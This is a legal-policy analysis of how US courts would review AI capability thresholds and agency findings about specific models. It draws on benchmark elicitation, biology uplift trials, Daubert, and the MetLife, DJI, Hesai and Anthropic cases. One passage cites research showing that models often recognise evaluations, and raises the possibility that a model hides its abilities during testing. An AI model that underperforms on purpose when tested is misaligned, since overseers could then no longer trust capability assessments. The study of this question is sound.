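Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. On InterCode-CTF, a hacking benchmark of roughly high-school-level puzzles, researchers at Google DeepMind reported a 29% success rate in early 2024, and a later team reached 72%. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (December 2024), Turtayev and colleagues reached 95% with better prompts, software tools and repeated attempts. The teams used different models, so elicitation explains only part of the increase. But a 70% threshold would mean little unless the rule also specified how much effort testers must put into elicitation.

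A developer might object that few users would go to such lengths. The agency could answer that serious attackers would. The EPA made a similar worst-case assumption when it designed its leaching test around careless disposal. Courts accepted that kind of assumption when the EPA had some evidence that it was realistic, and rejected it for wastes where the EPA had none. An agency regulating AI would therefore want examples of real attackers using similar tools.

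Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could distinguish tests from ordinary use, based on 1,000 transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect recognition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. This gives an agency a reason to distrust low capability scores, and perhaps to set a more cautious threshold, though it does not prove that the model hid any abilities. *Leather Industries* suggests that the agency would have to estimate how much test recognition lowers scores before adding a margin for it.

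### Test scores and practical help

Biology provides the clearest evidence of a gap between test scores and practical help. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered 43.8% of difficult questions about laboratory work, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialties. An agency might infer that such a model would greatly help a beginner in a laboratory.

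*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested that inference in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for tasks resembling steps in producing a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference easily explained by chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of these differences was statistically significant.

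A developer could use this trial much as the aluminum companies used the landfill data. If Congress had told an agency to regulate models that substantially help non-experts make biological weapons, a high score on written questions would by itself be weak evidence that a model does so, because the best direct test available found no clear benefit to novices.

The trial does not rule out that the models helped, however. So few people finished the core tasks that, by a rough calculation, the models could have changed the success rate by anything from a reduction of 9 percentage points to an increase of 6, and an increase of 6 would nearly double it. Under a statute like the one in *Ethyl*, an agency might combine the modest gains on individual tasks with expert opinion and the severity of a possible epidemic. A statute like OSHA's might require the agency to show that a significant risk was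 more likely than not, and this trial would not be enough to show that. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of December 2026, and the results provide little evidence about how much models help trained biologists. An agency considering a newer model would need a newer trial or a good explanation of why it could not wait for one.

### A cut-off with an error margin

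Suppose Congress tells the Commerce Department to require safeguards for models that "substantially increase" a novice's ability to carry out a damaging cyberattack. The department chooses a benchmark of 200 hacking tasks and concludes that models able to solve 70% of such tasks give substantial help. Because 200 tasks are only a sample, the department allows for error by regulating every model that scores at least 64%, including one company's model that scores 66%.

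The six-point margin comes from a standard calculation. If the tasks are independent and form a fair sample, a model with a true success rate of 70% will usually score between 64% and 76%. The rule would catch that model about 97% of the time. It would also catch a model with a true rate of 60% about 14% of the time, although the department does not consider such a model dangerous.

The department can defend the margin of error because it has calculated it and can explain why missing a dangerous model is worse than regulating a harmless one. The company would do better to object that the department could easily have reduced the margin, which would shrink to about three points with 800 tasks. McGarity and Wagner quote a D.C. Circuit ruling that an agency may not tolerate "needless uncertainties in its central assumptions" when it could resolve them. If adding 600 tasks would take a week, the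 department needs a good reason for not adding them.

The company's best argument is against the 70% threshold. Suppose the department tested only two models with human volunteers. The model that scored 50% on the benchmark made no difference, and the one that scored 85% tripled the number of successful attacks on a practice network. The department then picked 70% as a plausible point in between. During the comment period, the company submits its own trial, in which 33 of 300 volunteers succeeded with its model and 30 of 300 succeeded with only the internet. It argues that the benchmark does not predict practical help from this model, just as the leaching test did not predict what came out of the landfill.

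The department might reply that choosing a number between two tested models is not guesswork, and that under *Chlorine Chemistry* it could pick a cautious figure within the range its evidence supports. It could also criticize the company's trial, perhaps because the volunteers had only an hour to learn the tool or because the model refused many requests that an attacker could have rephrased. Those would be good answers if the department had given them in the final rule. If it had only repeated there that 66% is more than 64%, it would probably lose, even if the benchmark was sound.

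The strongest evidence would come from models near the cut-off. Suppose the department had tested a model that scored 65%, and 57 of 300 volunteers had succeeded with it, compared with 30 of 300 without it. The difference would probably not be due to chance. The company could still argue that an increase from 10% to 19% is not "substantial", but its trial would then conflict with the department's, and judges usually let agencies choose between conflicting studies. Without results for models scoring between 50% and 85%, the department would have little evidence to counter the company's data.

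The department could also strengthen the rule by letting companies near the cut-off request a second test on new tasks. In 1989 the Fifth Circuit generally upheld limits on chemical plants' wastewater, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1989). A U.S. Department of Justice brief explains that those limits allowed for normal statistical variation, and that the court expected plants either to be able to fix the cause of any higher reading or to have a legal excuse for it. A developer cannot fix an unlucky score in the same way, but a second test would give it a chance to show that the first was wrong.

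## Do the rules on expert evidence apply to an agency's findings?

The rules on expert evidence usually do not apply to an agency's findings. In a federal trial, the judge must keep unreliable expert testimony from the jury, but a court reviewing an agency's rule normally hears no witnesses and asks only whether the agency handled its evidence reasonably. The stricter evidence rules do apply if the government sues a developer for a penalty in federal court, so an AI evaluation that was good enough to support an agency's rule may get much closer scrutiny at a later trial.

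### What a trial judge checks

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993). Two families claimed that Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug for pregnant women, had caused their sons' birth defects. The lower courts rejected the families' experts because other scientists did not generally accept their methods. The Court held that Federal Rule of Evidence 702 calls for a broader inquiry into reliability. The committee notes in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) list five factors from the decision: whether anyone can test the method, whether it has gone through peer review, how often it gives wrong results, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists accept it.

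Under the current text of Rule 702, the party offering an expert must show that each of these is more likely than not:

- The expert's knowledge will help the jury or judge decide a disputed fact.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data. Someone who ran a model once on 30 hacking tasks might fall short.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. A tester could not go from "this model solved 66% of the puzzles" to "this model could shut down a power grid" without further evidence.

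The 2023 amendment responded to judges who had let juries decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied a method properly. The committee called those rulings incorrect because the judge must first be satisfied on both points. It also wanted judges to receive an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible. AI testers would do well to prepare similar estimates for their own methods.

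Rule 702 requires an expert's method to be reliable, but the party offering the testimony does not have to prove that the conclusion is correct, so experts who contradict each other may both testify. According to the advisory committee's notes from 2000, judges seldom exclude experts. A developer could not keep out a benchmark score merely by showing that AI benchmarks have known weaknesses.

### Why agencies are outside the rule

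The Federal Rules of Evidence govern federal courts. An agency writing a rule collects studies, test results and public comments, and usually hears no witnesses whose testimony could be excluded. Agencies that hold hearings generally follow looser rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for example, may admit hearsay that a court would refuse, according to the opinion in *SEC v. Jarkesy* reproduced by FindLaw (2024). The opinion, as quoted by Cooley PubCo (2024), adds that a reviewing court must accept the SEC's findings if the record sufficiently supports them, even when they rest on such evidence.

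Some judges still apply the idea behind *Daubert* to agencies. In *Niam v. Ashcroft* (2004), an asylum case, the Seventh Circuit wrote that the "spirit of *Daubert*" applies to them because an opinion with no reliable basis can hardly be substantial evidence. A company can use this reasoning to argue that an agency's evidence is weak, but it has no right to a separate ruling on each expert.

### What binds the agency instead

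Five other sets of rules affect the quality of an agency's evidence, and a private party can enforce only some of them.

The first is the rule that confines the court to the administrative record. The Supreme Court stated it in *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), and either side can ask a judge to enforce it. The exceptions are narrow. A court can order the agency to add documents that it considered but left out, such as a second evaluation in which the model scored lower. Judges may also accept background material that explains a technical term, and some, notably in the Ninth Circuit, look outside the record to see whether the agency overlooked a relevant factor. A court can also inquire into the agency's motives if there is a strong showing of bad faith. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), evidence from outside the original record helped persuade the Supreme Court that the official reason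 for adding a citizenship question to the census was contrived. None of these exceptions would normally let a developer submit a new experiment to prove that the agency was wrong.

Section 556(d) of the APA applies to formal hearings, which agencies must hold only when a statute calls for a decision on the record after a hearing. The agency may receive any oral or documentary evidence, though it should exclude what is irrelevant or repetitious. Its order must rest on "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence", and the parties may cross-examine witnesses as needed for full disclosure of the facts. A company can enforce these requirements by asking a court to set the order aside.

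An agency may want to keep its test questions secret so that they do not leak into training data. *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a dispute over disability benefits, offers some support for this. A job-market expert had refused to hand over the private surveys behind her estimates. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that her refusal did not automatically prevent her testimony from counting as substantial evidence, though such a refusal could weigh against an expert in some cases.

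The Information Quality Act of 2000 is of limited use to developers because courts have mostly refused to enforce it. The act told the White House budget office to issue guidelines on the quality and objectivity of information that agencies publish, and it lets affected people ask for corrections. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a trade group and the US Chamber of Commerce sought the data behind government statements that eating less salt lowers blood pressure. The Fourth Circuit ruled that the act creates no legal right to information or to its correctness. A developer could still file a correction request while a rule is pending, which would at least put its objection before the agency.

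Clauses requiring the "best available science" are enforceable because they are part of the statute the agency acts under. The outcome of *Chlorine Chemistry*, the chloroform case, depended on one. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court let ranchers and irrigation districts sue under a similar clause in the Endangered Species Act, reasoning that the clause was partly meant to prevent needless economic harm from overzealous officials. But courts have generally read such clauses to forbid an agency from ignoring better evidence, not to require it to commission new studies. The Toxic Substances Control Act is more specific. Since 2016 it has required the EPA to consider whether a method suits its intended use, how well the agency has described the uncertainty, and how far others have independently verified or peer-reviewed the work. Under a similar clause in an AI law, a court would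 ask questions close to those it asks under *Daubert*.

The May 2025 executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* covers much of the same ground, calling for federal science that is reproducible, open about error and uncertainty, and subject to unbiased peer review. It makes political appointees responsible for compliance. Like most executive orders, it states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A company could try arguing instead that an agency acted arbitrarily by departing without explanation from its own policy under the order.

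### The case for a "regulatory Daubert"

Some lawyers want judges to review agency science more like they review expert testimony at trial. In *Regulatory Daubert*, Raul and Dwyer (2003) argue that judges could do this within the APA's existing standards of review. They reason that if private litigants are entitled to sound science in a dispute over their own interests, the public should be entitled to it too when an agency makes national policy.

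One objection is that judges may not improve the science. In *What To Do About Federal Agency Science*, Bernstein (2015) accepts that *Daubert* has improved expert evidence in lawsuits over toxic substances but sees little reason to think courts handle scientific questions better than agencies do. In *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy*, Faigman notes that many lawyers, and therefore many judges, gave up on mathematics and science early. He proposes peer review to help courts with the technical questions they already face.

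The stronger objection is that some statutes call for precautionary decisions on incomplete evidence, as Schachtman Law's *Professor Bernstein's Critique of Regulatory Daubert* points out. A judge who demanded trial-quality proof would be changing what Congress asked the agency to do. *Ethyl*, the leaded gasoline case, lets an agency combine pieces of evidence that would not be convincing alone. Trial judges applying *Daubert*, by contrast, have sometimes examined studies one at a time and rejected each, as the judge did in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), a dispute over whether certain chemicals had promoted a man's lung cancer.

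The proposal would also add less than its supporters may expect. Courts can already reject badly reasoned conclusions under *State Farm* and unrealistic tests under *Columbia Falls*. The proposal would mainly change the burden, if the agency had to show that each method was reliable before using it. That would matter most for new methods with little published validation, including many AI evaluations.

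### Penalty suits bring Rule 702 back

Rule 702 applies when the government sues for a penalty in federal court, and *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) may require the government to bring more penalty cases there. The SEC accused George Jarkesy, an investment adviser, of misleading investors, tried the case before its own administrative law judge, and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that he was entitled to a jury under the Seventh Amendment, which preserves jury trials in suits like those common-law courts used to hear. The Court reasoned that common-law courts traditionally imposed penalties meant to punish, and that the SEC's charges closely resembled common-law fraud.

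The Court left an exception for "public rights", matters that Congress may assign to an agency without a jury. It also did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which allowed in-house penalties for breaking federal workplace safety rules that resembled a detailed building code. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) describes appeals courts applying the exception differently. The Third Circuit let the Federal Aviation Administration keep its in-house penalties for shipping flammable paint by air, because the rules were technical instructions that did not come from the common law. The Fifth Circuit gave a vape seller a jury trial, comparing the sale of unauthorized products with old lawsuits over bad food and wine. By September 2026 the Supreme Court had agreed to review a third case, about penalties against a farm that employed foreign workers.

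By analogy, an agency would have a better chance of being allowed to impose penalties in-house for violating a detailed AI testing protocol than for lying about a model's safety, which resembles fraud. In the Fifth Circuit, it might not be allowed to penalize even protocol violations in-house.

Congress can avoid much of this uncertainty by making the agency's penalty order provisional. In the Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), the FCC had assessed $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon over their handling of customers' location data. A company can either pay and ask an appeals court to review the order on the administrative record, without a jury, or refuse to pay and wait for the Justice Department to sue. In that suit, a jury hears the case afresh and the commission's findings have no effect. The Court upheld the scheme because nobody has to pay before that trial.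 The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) cites a brief that found at least eleven other federal statutes with similar procedures.

State penalty suits follow different rules. The Seventh Amendment does not bind state courts, and neither does Rule 702. California judges have their own duty to exclude speculative expert opinion, under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). Courts in New York and Illinois still ask whether specialists generally accept a novel scientific method, the test that the Supreme Court abandoned for federal courts in *Daubert*. Evidence from a new way of testing AI models might be harder to admit there than in federal court.

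### Rereading the agency's interpretation

A court in an enforcement case can also reconsider what the statute means. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp.* (2025), a medical practice sued over unsolicited fax advertisements. While the case was pending, the FCC announced that the law did not cover faxes received through online services. The trial court treated that reading as binding, which reduced a large class action to 12 faxes and $6,000 in damages. The Supreme Court reversed, 6–3, holding that trial judges in enforcement cases must interpret the statute for themselves while giving the agency's view appropriate respect.

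That is the default unless Congress clearly rules out such late challenges. The Court added that a defendant may also be able to argue that the rule was arbitrary and capricious. A developer that missed the deadline for challenging a threshold could therefore still contest it when sued. But a developer that had already challenged the threshold and lost might not be allowed to raise the same question again, and a trial judge may have to follow an earlier ruling by the appeals court above.

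### One evaluation in two courts

The hypothetical Commerce Department rule from the previous section requires safeguards for any model that solves at least 64% of 200 hacking tasks. The department tested one company's model, which solved 132 tasks, or 66%. During the comment period, the company objects that the solutions to 20 tasks had leaked into its training data and that the model solved all 20. Without them, it solved 112 of 180, or 62%. The department rewrites the 20 tasks and tests the model on them again. The model solves 17 of them, for a total of 129 of 200, or 64.5%. The department explains this in the final rule.

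The company challenges the rule in an appeals court. The judges ask whether the department considered the objection and answered it reasonably, which it probably did on these facts. They do not decide whether the rewriting removed the effect of the leak. Meanwhile, the company has rewritten the tasks more thoroughly, and its model now solves only 9 of the 20, which would lower the total to 60.5%. That result is not in the record, so the court will normally ignore it and uphold the threshold.

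The company then releases the model without safeguards. The Justice Department sues for a penalty under a statute that, like the FCC's, provides for a fresh trial. The government now has to prove that the model reached 64%. Its tester must explain the rewriting to a trial judge, who decides under Rule 702 whether the method was reliable enough to present to the jury. The company can question the tester under oath, obtain the test logs and offer its own expert with the 60.5% result. The judge would probably let both experts testify, and the jury would decide whom to believe. The appeals court's ruling would not settle whether the model reached 64%, because that court considered only whether the agency's finding was reasonable.

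If the law still allows the company to argue that 64% was not a sensible cut-off or that the benchmark does not predict real attacks, the judge would decide those objections, not the jury, because they challenge the rule itself. The trial would be broader if the law covered models that "substantially increase" a novice's ability to attack and treated the score only as evidence. The government's expert would then have to connect success on the benchmark with practical help to a novice, and Rule 702 would apply to that inference too.

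A statute could also attach duties to any model that the department has named in an official finding. The government might then need to prove only that the department had named the model and that the company ignored those duties. The company would argue that this takes the main factual dispute away from the jury. *AT&T* does not clearly resolve that argument, because the order in that case imposed no duty before trial. If the argument failed, the company could contest the evaluation only by challenging the finding directly, on the department's record.

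## What happens when an agency makes a finding about one company or one product?

A company that an agency singles out usually has more procedural rights than one covered by a general rule. It can often insist on seeing the agency's unclassified evidence and responding to it before the decision becomes final. But courts still defer to the agency on facts, especially when it invokes national security. A company that wins on procedure may also stay designated while the agency corrects its mistake. No court appears to have reviewed a finding that an AI model is dangerous. The closest cases concern a large insurer, several Chinese technology companies and, in 2026, the AI developer Anthropic.

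### How a finding differs from a rule

The distinction goes back to two Supreme Court cases about property taxes in Denver. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city charged landowners for paving their street, based on how much each lot had benefited. The Court held that the owners were entitled to a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%, and the Court held that no individual owner had a right to be heard. An industry-wide AI threshold resembles the increase in *Bi-Metallic*, while a finding that one named model can help with cyberattacks resembles the charges in *Londoner*.

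The APA gives a singled-out company little procedural protection, because its notice-and-comment procedure is for rules and its formal hearing procedures apply only when another statute requires a hearing. The company's procedural rights therefore come mainly from the statute behind the finding and from the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from taking liberty or property "without due process of law". Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges decide how much process is due by weighing the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest in acting quickly or saving money.

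The administrative record for an individual finding is also narrower than the record for a rule, which may contain thousands of comments, including those of rival companies. For a finding, the record may contain a few internal memos and whatever the company sent in, which will be nothing if the agency gave no warning.

A company may also ask a court to suspend the finding while the case continues. The court considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that winning later could not undo, and how a suspension would affect the government and the public.

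### MetLife and the risk of failure

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of federal regulators. The council can place a company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's financial distress could threaten the country's financial stability. It designated the insurer MetLife as "systemically important" in this sense in December 2014. Hughes Hubbard's *Risk Is in the Eye of the Beholder* lists only three other designated companies: AIG, Prudential and General Electric.

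MetLife had received the advance notice and hearing the statute required, so its lawsuit mainly challenged the council's reasoning. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Collyer (2016) rescinded the designation. She accepted that MetLife was the kind of financial company the council could designate, according to Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC’s “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation* (2016), but called the process "fatally flawed".

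Her first objection concerned the likelihood of distress. The council's 2012 guidance listed six factors. Three, including size and links to other firms, concerned how much damage a company's failure would do. The other three, including debt and access to cash, concerned how vulnerable the company was to distress. In MetLife's case, the council assumed distress and used all six factors to judge the damage. It told the court that the guidance had never required an estimate of probability, according to the case summary in Midpage's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. Collyer concluded that the council had changed its approach without admitting or explaining it, which *Fox*, the case on swear words, does not allow.

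She also found that the council had not applied its own definition of a threat to financial stability. It had added up other firms' gross exposures to MetLife without projecting what they would lose. A bank that has lent $1 billion against good collateral, for example, might lose very little if the borrower fails.

Collyer's last objection was that the council had refused to weigh the cost of designation to MetLife. The statute requires the council to consider any other "risk-related factors" that it deems appropriate, and Collyer held, following *Michigan v. EPA*, that these included that cost. According to Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*, she reasoned that a council that ignores costs cannot know whether a designation does significantly more harm than good. This is the most debatable part of the ruling, since the cost of supervision is not obviously a "risk-related"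 factor.

The government appealed, but the appeals court never ruled. A new administration took office in 2017, and the parties dropped the case in January 2018. By October 2018 the council had released the other three companies too. In its 2019 guidance, the council promised to assess both the likelihood of distress and the costs of designation before acting, but it withdrew that promise in its 2023 guidance.

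The objection about guidance is probably the most useful warning for an AI agency. If the agency announced that it would give each model ten attempts per task, then gave one company's model a hundred and found it dangerous, the company could win in court without showing that its model is safe. The agency could also repeat the council's error about likelihood if it promised to estimate the probability of an attack, then assumed an attack and estimated only the damage. The ruling on cost would apply only if the statute used similarly open wording. A law requiring the agency to designate every model with a stated capability would leave little room for considering cost.

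### Chinese technology companies and the Pentagon's lists

In January 2021 the Defense Department listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company" under a 1999 law. The listing would have barred Americans from investing in the company. The department relied mainly on Xiaomi's plans to invest in 5G and AI, and on a state award to its founder that hundreds of other Chinese entrepreneurs had received.

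Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing in March 2021 with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending the final ruling. He based it on the APA and did not need to decide whether the listing violated the Constitution. The law covered companies "affiliated with" the Chinese military or government, a phrase he read to require effective control or common ownership. The department had little evidence of either and had barely explained its conclusion. Contreras also doubted that important security interests were at stake, because the department had not used the power for almost twenty years. The department agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list that May.

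Congress had meanwhile passed a broader law, Section 1260H of the 2021 defense authorization act. It requires a yearly list of "Chinese military companies", including any "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, and DJI, which makes drones, both sued after being listed.

The trial judge, Paul Friedman, ruled against both in 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025) reports that he rejected the argument that any company meeting one of the statute's detailed criteria automatically counts as a contributor, and required a separate showing that the company contributes to the defense industry. He interpreted the statute independently, as *Loper Bright* requires, and then ruled for the government because the department had enough evidence that Hesai contributes.

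On appeal, in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Bradley Garcia (2026) wrote for a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel, which did not decide whether the department had to show a contribution because both sides agreed that it did. The panel was generous to the department on the facts. The department had found that DJI was receiving Chinese state aid, based largely on a news article that said DJI had become a "National Enterprise Technology Center" and that such centers enjoy subsidies and tax breaks. DJI objected that being eligible for benefits does not prove receiving them, but the court thought the department could reasonably infer that DJI received them.

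DJI also complained that the department had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which DJI said had the same status. That argument failed because the department had never considered those companies. An agency must explain why it departs from its earlier decisions in similar cases, but it need not investigate every similar company before acting against one.

DJI did win on one point. The department had blacked out its entire explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defense industry. Friedman had not read the classified version and pieced together a justification from other parts of the report and the government's legal briefs. The D.C. Circuit reversed that part of the ruling because, under *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency itself gave. It sent the case back so that Friedman could read the classified reasons and consider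 whether DJI or its lawyers should have some access to them.

Four days later, Hesai won on constitutional grounds. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, explained that the government must provide due process when it both damages a company's reputation and takes away a legal right. The listing did both by publicly labeling Hesai a Chinese military company and excluding it from certain federal contracts. The department therefore had to show Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making the listing final. DJI's due process claim had failed because DJI argued instead that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, even though it was still the market leader.

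The government argued that national security excused the lack of notice. Garcia replied that the government needed a "particularized" reason for delaying notice, such as a real danger that Hesai would hide its ties if warned. Hesai already knew the department was watching it, because it had been on an earlier list. Hesai also did not have to prove that its response would have changed the outcome. But the court left the 2024 listing in place while the department corrected its procedure. The department had already listed Hesai again in June 2026.

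### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began over a contract. The department wanted Claude models to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop all commercial dealings with it. Formal notices followed on March 4.

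The department used two statutes, which led to lawsuits in two courts. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military computer systems. Anthropic challenged its designation under that section in a federal trial court in California, relying on the APA and the Constitution. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from a 2018 federal purchasing law that sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit and lists its own grounds for review, which are similar to the APA's. In both courts, Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it due process, exceeded its authority under the statute, and acted arbitrarily.

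| Date in 2026 | Court and statute | Result | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | California trial court, Section 3252 | Temporarily blocked the designation and the February orders | Anthropic was likely to win |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit, Section 4713 | Refused to suspend the designation | Military needs outweighed Anthropic's financial losses |
| August 27 | California trial court, Section 3252 | Final ruling for Anthropic on most claims | Free speech, due process and the APA |
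| September 25 | D.C. Circuit, Section 4713 | Upheld the designation, 2–1 | Enough evidence, and no violation of the statute or the Constitution |

The early rulings came two weeks apart and reached opposite results. The D.C. Circuit described Anthropic's side of the balance as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as MeriTalk reported. It weighed that against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The court agreed to hear the case quickly, but the decision still came six and a half months after filing.

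Judge Rita Lin's final ruling in California is the more detailed of the decisions on AI technology. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, whose main claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to models after delivery, and the department tested each new model before using it.

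On the APA claims, Lin interpreted Section 3252 herself. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system. She concluded that this covered only covert acts, not open insistence on contract terms. The department had also not discussed less intrusive measures, which the statute required it to do, and she found the designation arbitrary. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order barring all commercial dealings.

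Her constitutional rulings did not depend on that reading. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also applied *Hesai*, decided nine days earlier, and held that the department should have given Anthropic its unclassified reasons and a chance to reply. A reply could have corrected the mistake about remote access before the designation took effect.

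Lin's handling of evidence could help other AI developers. Judges reviewing constitutional claims can often look beyond the administrative record, so she considered Anthropic's sworn explanations of how its models work. She also used one of these explanations as technical background for the APA claims, because the record contained nothing on the subject. The government objected that Anthropic should have sent the explanation to the department first. Lin answered that Anthropic had not learned the basis for the designation until after it sued.

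The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result a month later. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing security tasks that the department considered authorized (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed a risk covered by the statute (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility and that he had not violated the Constitution.

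The wording of the statutes may explain part of the split. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may manipulate a product's design. It therefore fits better than Section 3252 when a supplier has strong views about how the military should use its product.

The courts also differed on national-security deference, the extra weight judges give to the executive branch's predictions about threats. Lin accepted that she owed the government deference but found no concrete reason to suspect sabotage. She noted that the department kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, writing on March 4 that the two sides were "very close". She also noted that the government later discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted a reasonable fear about what Anthropic might do as sufficient. The courts seem to disagree mostly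 about how much evidence of a supplier's intentions the military needs before it stops relying on that supplier.

Neither case is necessarily over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the case was still pending in November. Rehearing could clarify how the panel's decision fits with *Hesai*, which required notice before a designation. After the California ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. In the meantime, Anthropic has won against one designation and remains subject to the other.

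### What this means for a finding that one model is dangerous

The Anthropic cases concern what a supplier might do to its own model, not what users could do with it. They also concern the government's choice of suppliers, where officials have wide discretion. An agency that kept a dangerous model off the whole market would impose a heavier burden and could not rely on that discretion. It might still claim national-security deference for a finding about biological weapons or attacks on the power grid, but that claim would be harder to make for a finding about, say, consumer fraud.

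Suppose the Commerce Department tentatively finds that a company's model can help attack power grids. Some of the department's tests use public software, while others imitate classified weaknesses in real equipment. If the finding would publicly label the model dangerous and restrict its sale, *Hesai* suggests that the department must first share its unclassified evidence with the company and accept a written reply. The company might point out that the testers used a version without the safeguards customers get, or gave the model a password that a real attacker would not have.

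The department could probably keep the classified tests from the company and show them privately to the judge. Section 1260H expressly allows this for the Chinese military list, and an AI statute could do the same. But *DJI* requires the judge to review the reasons the agency actually gave, even if they are secret. If the agency based its finding on a public score of 40% and a classified score of 90%, the court could not uphold it just because government lawyers later argued that 40% was enough. The company would have to rebut a test it had never seen, so it would benefit from a summary of the type of task, the number of attempts and the tools allowed. Some AI companies have staff with security clearances, and Anthropic held a top-secret facility clearance. An agency would have a weaker case for showing such a company nothing.

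Test questions that are secret but not classified are harder to withhold, because *Hesai* requires the government to disclose the unclassified material it intends to rely on. A sensible compromise would be to show the questions to a few of the company's experts under a confidentiality order. No court appears to have decided whether that would be enough.

An agency could act first and hear the company afterwards if it had a specific reason to hurry. The strongest example is probably a developer about to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works. Once others have copied them, no later order can recall them. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), when it allowed officials to seize a yacht without warning because the owner could have moved or hidden it. The argument would be much weaker for a model that customers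 had been using for six months with no sign of an attack. Emergency orders under a law such as the proposed FRONTIER Act would raise the same issue.

A developer might also object that a rival's model is just as capable. Under *DJI*, that objection would probably fail if the agency had never examined the rival. It would be much stronger if the agency had tested both models, found similar scores and cleared only the rival's without explanation. Testing every leading model would therefore give an agency better evidence but also more decisions to reconcile with one another.

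Even a strong procedural case may not get a model back on the market quickly. Hesai waited 22 months from its October 2024 listing for a ruling that left the listing in place. A court might be less willing to leave a flawed finding in force if the finding stopped a company from selling its main product, but the government would argue that releasing a dangerous model could do irreversible harm. The developer's best chance of timely relief would be an early order suspending the finding, and the two courts in Anthropic's case disagreed within two weeks about whether to grant one.

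## Can agencies set AI thresholds under existing law, and how much may Congress delegate?

Existing law probably lets an agency require AI developers to report on their most advanced models, but it gives much weaker support for requiring them to get permission before a release. Since 2023, two administrations have tried to single out such models without a new statute. None of these attempts left a binding threshold in force, and no court appears to have ruled on any of them. Congress could delegate the choice of a threshold fairly freely, as long as it gave the agency a goal and limited its power.

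### Reports under a Korean War law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) set compute thresholds to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that these interim thresholds, not the order's broader risk-based definition, determined who had to report to the government.

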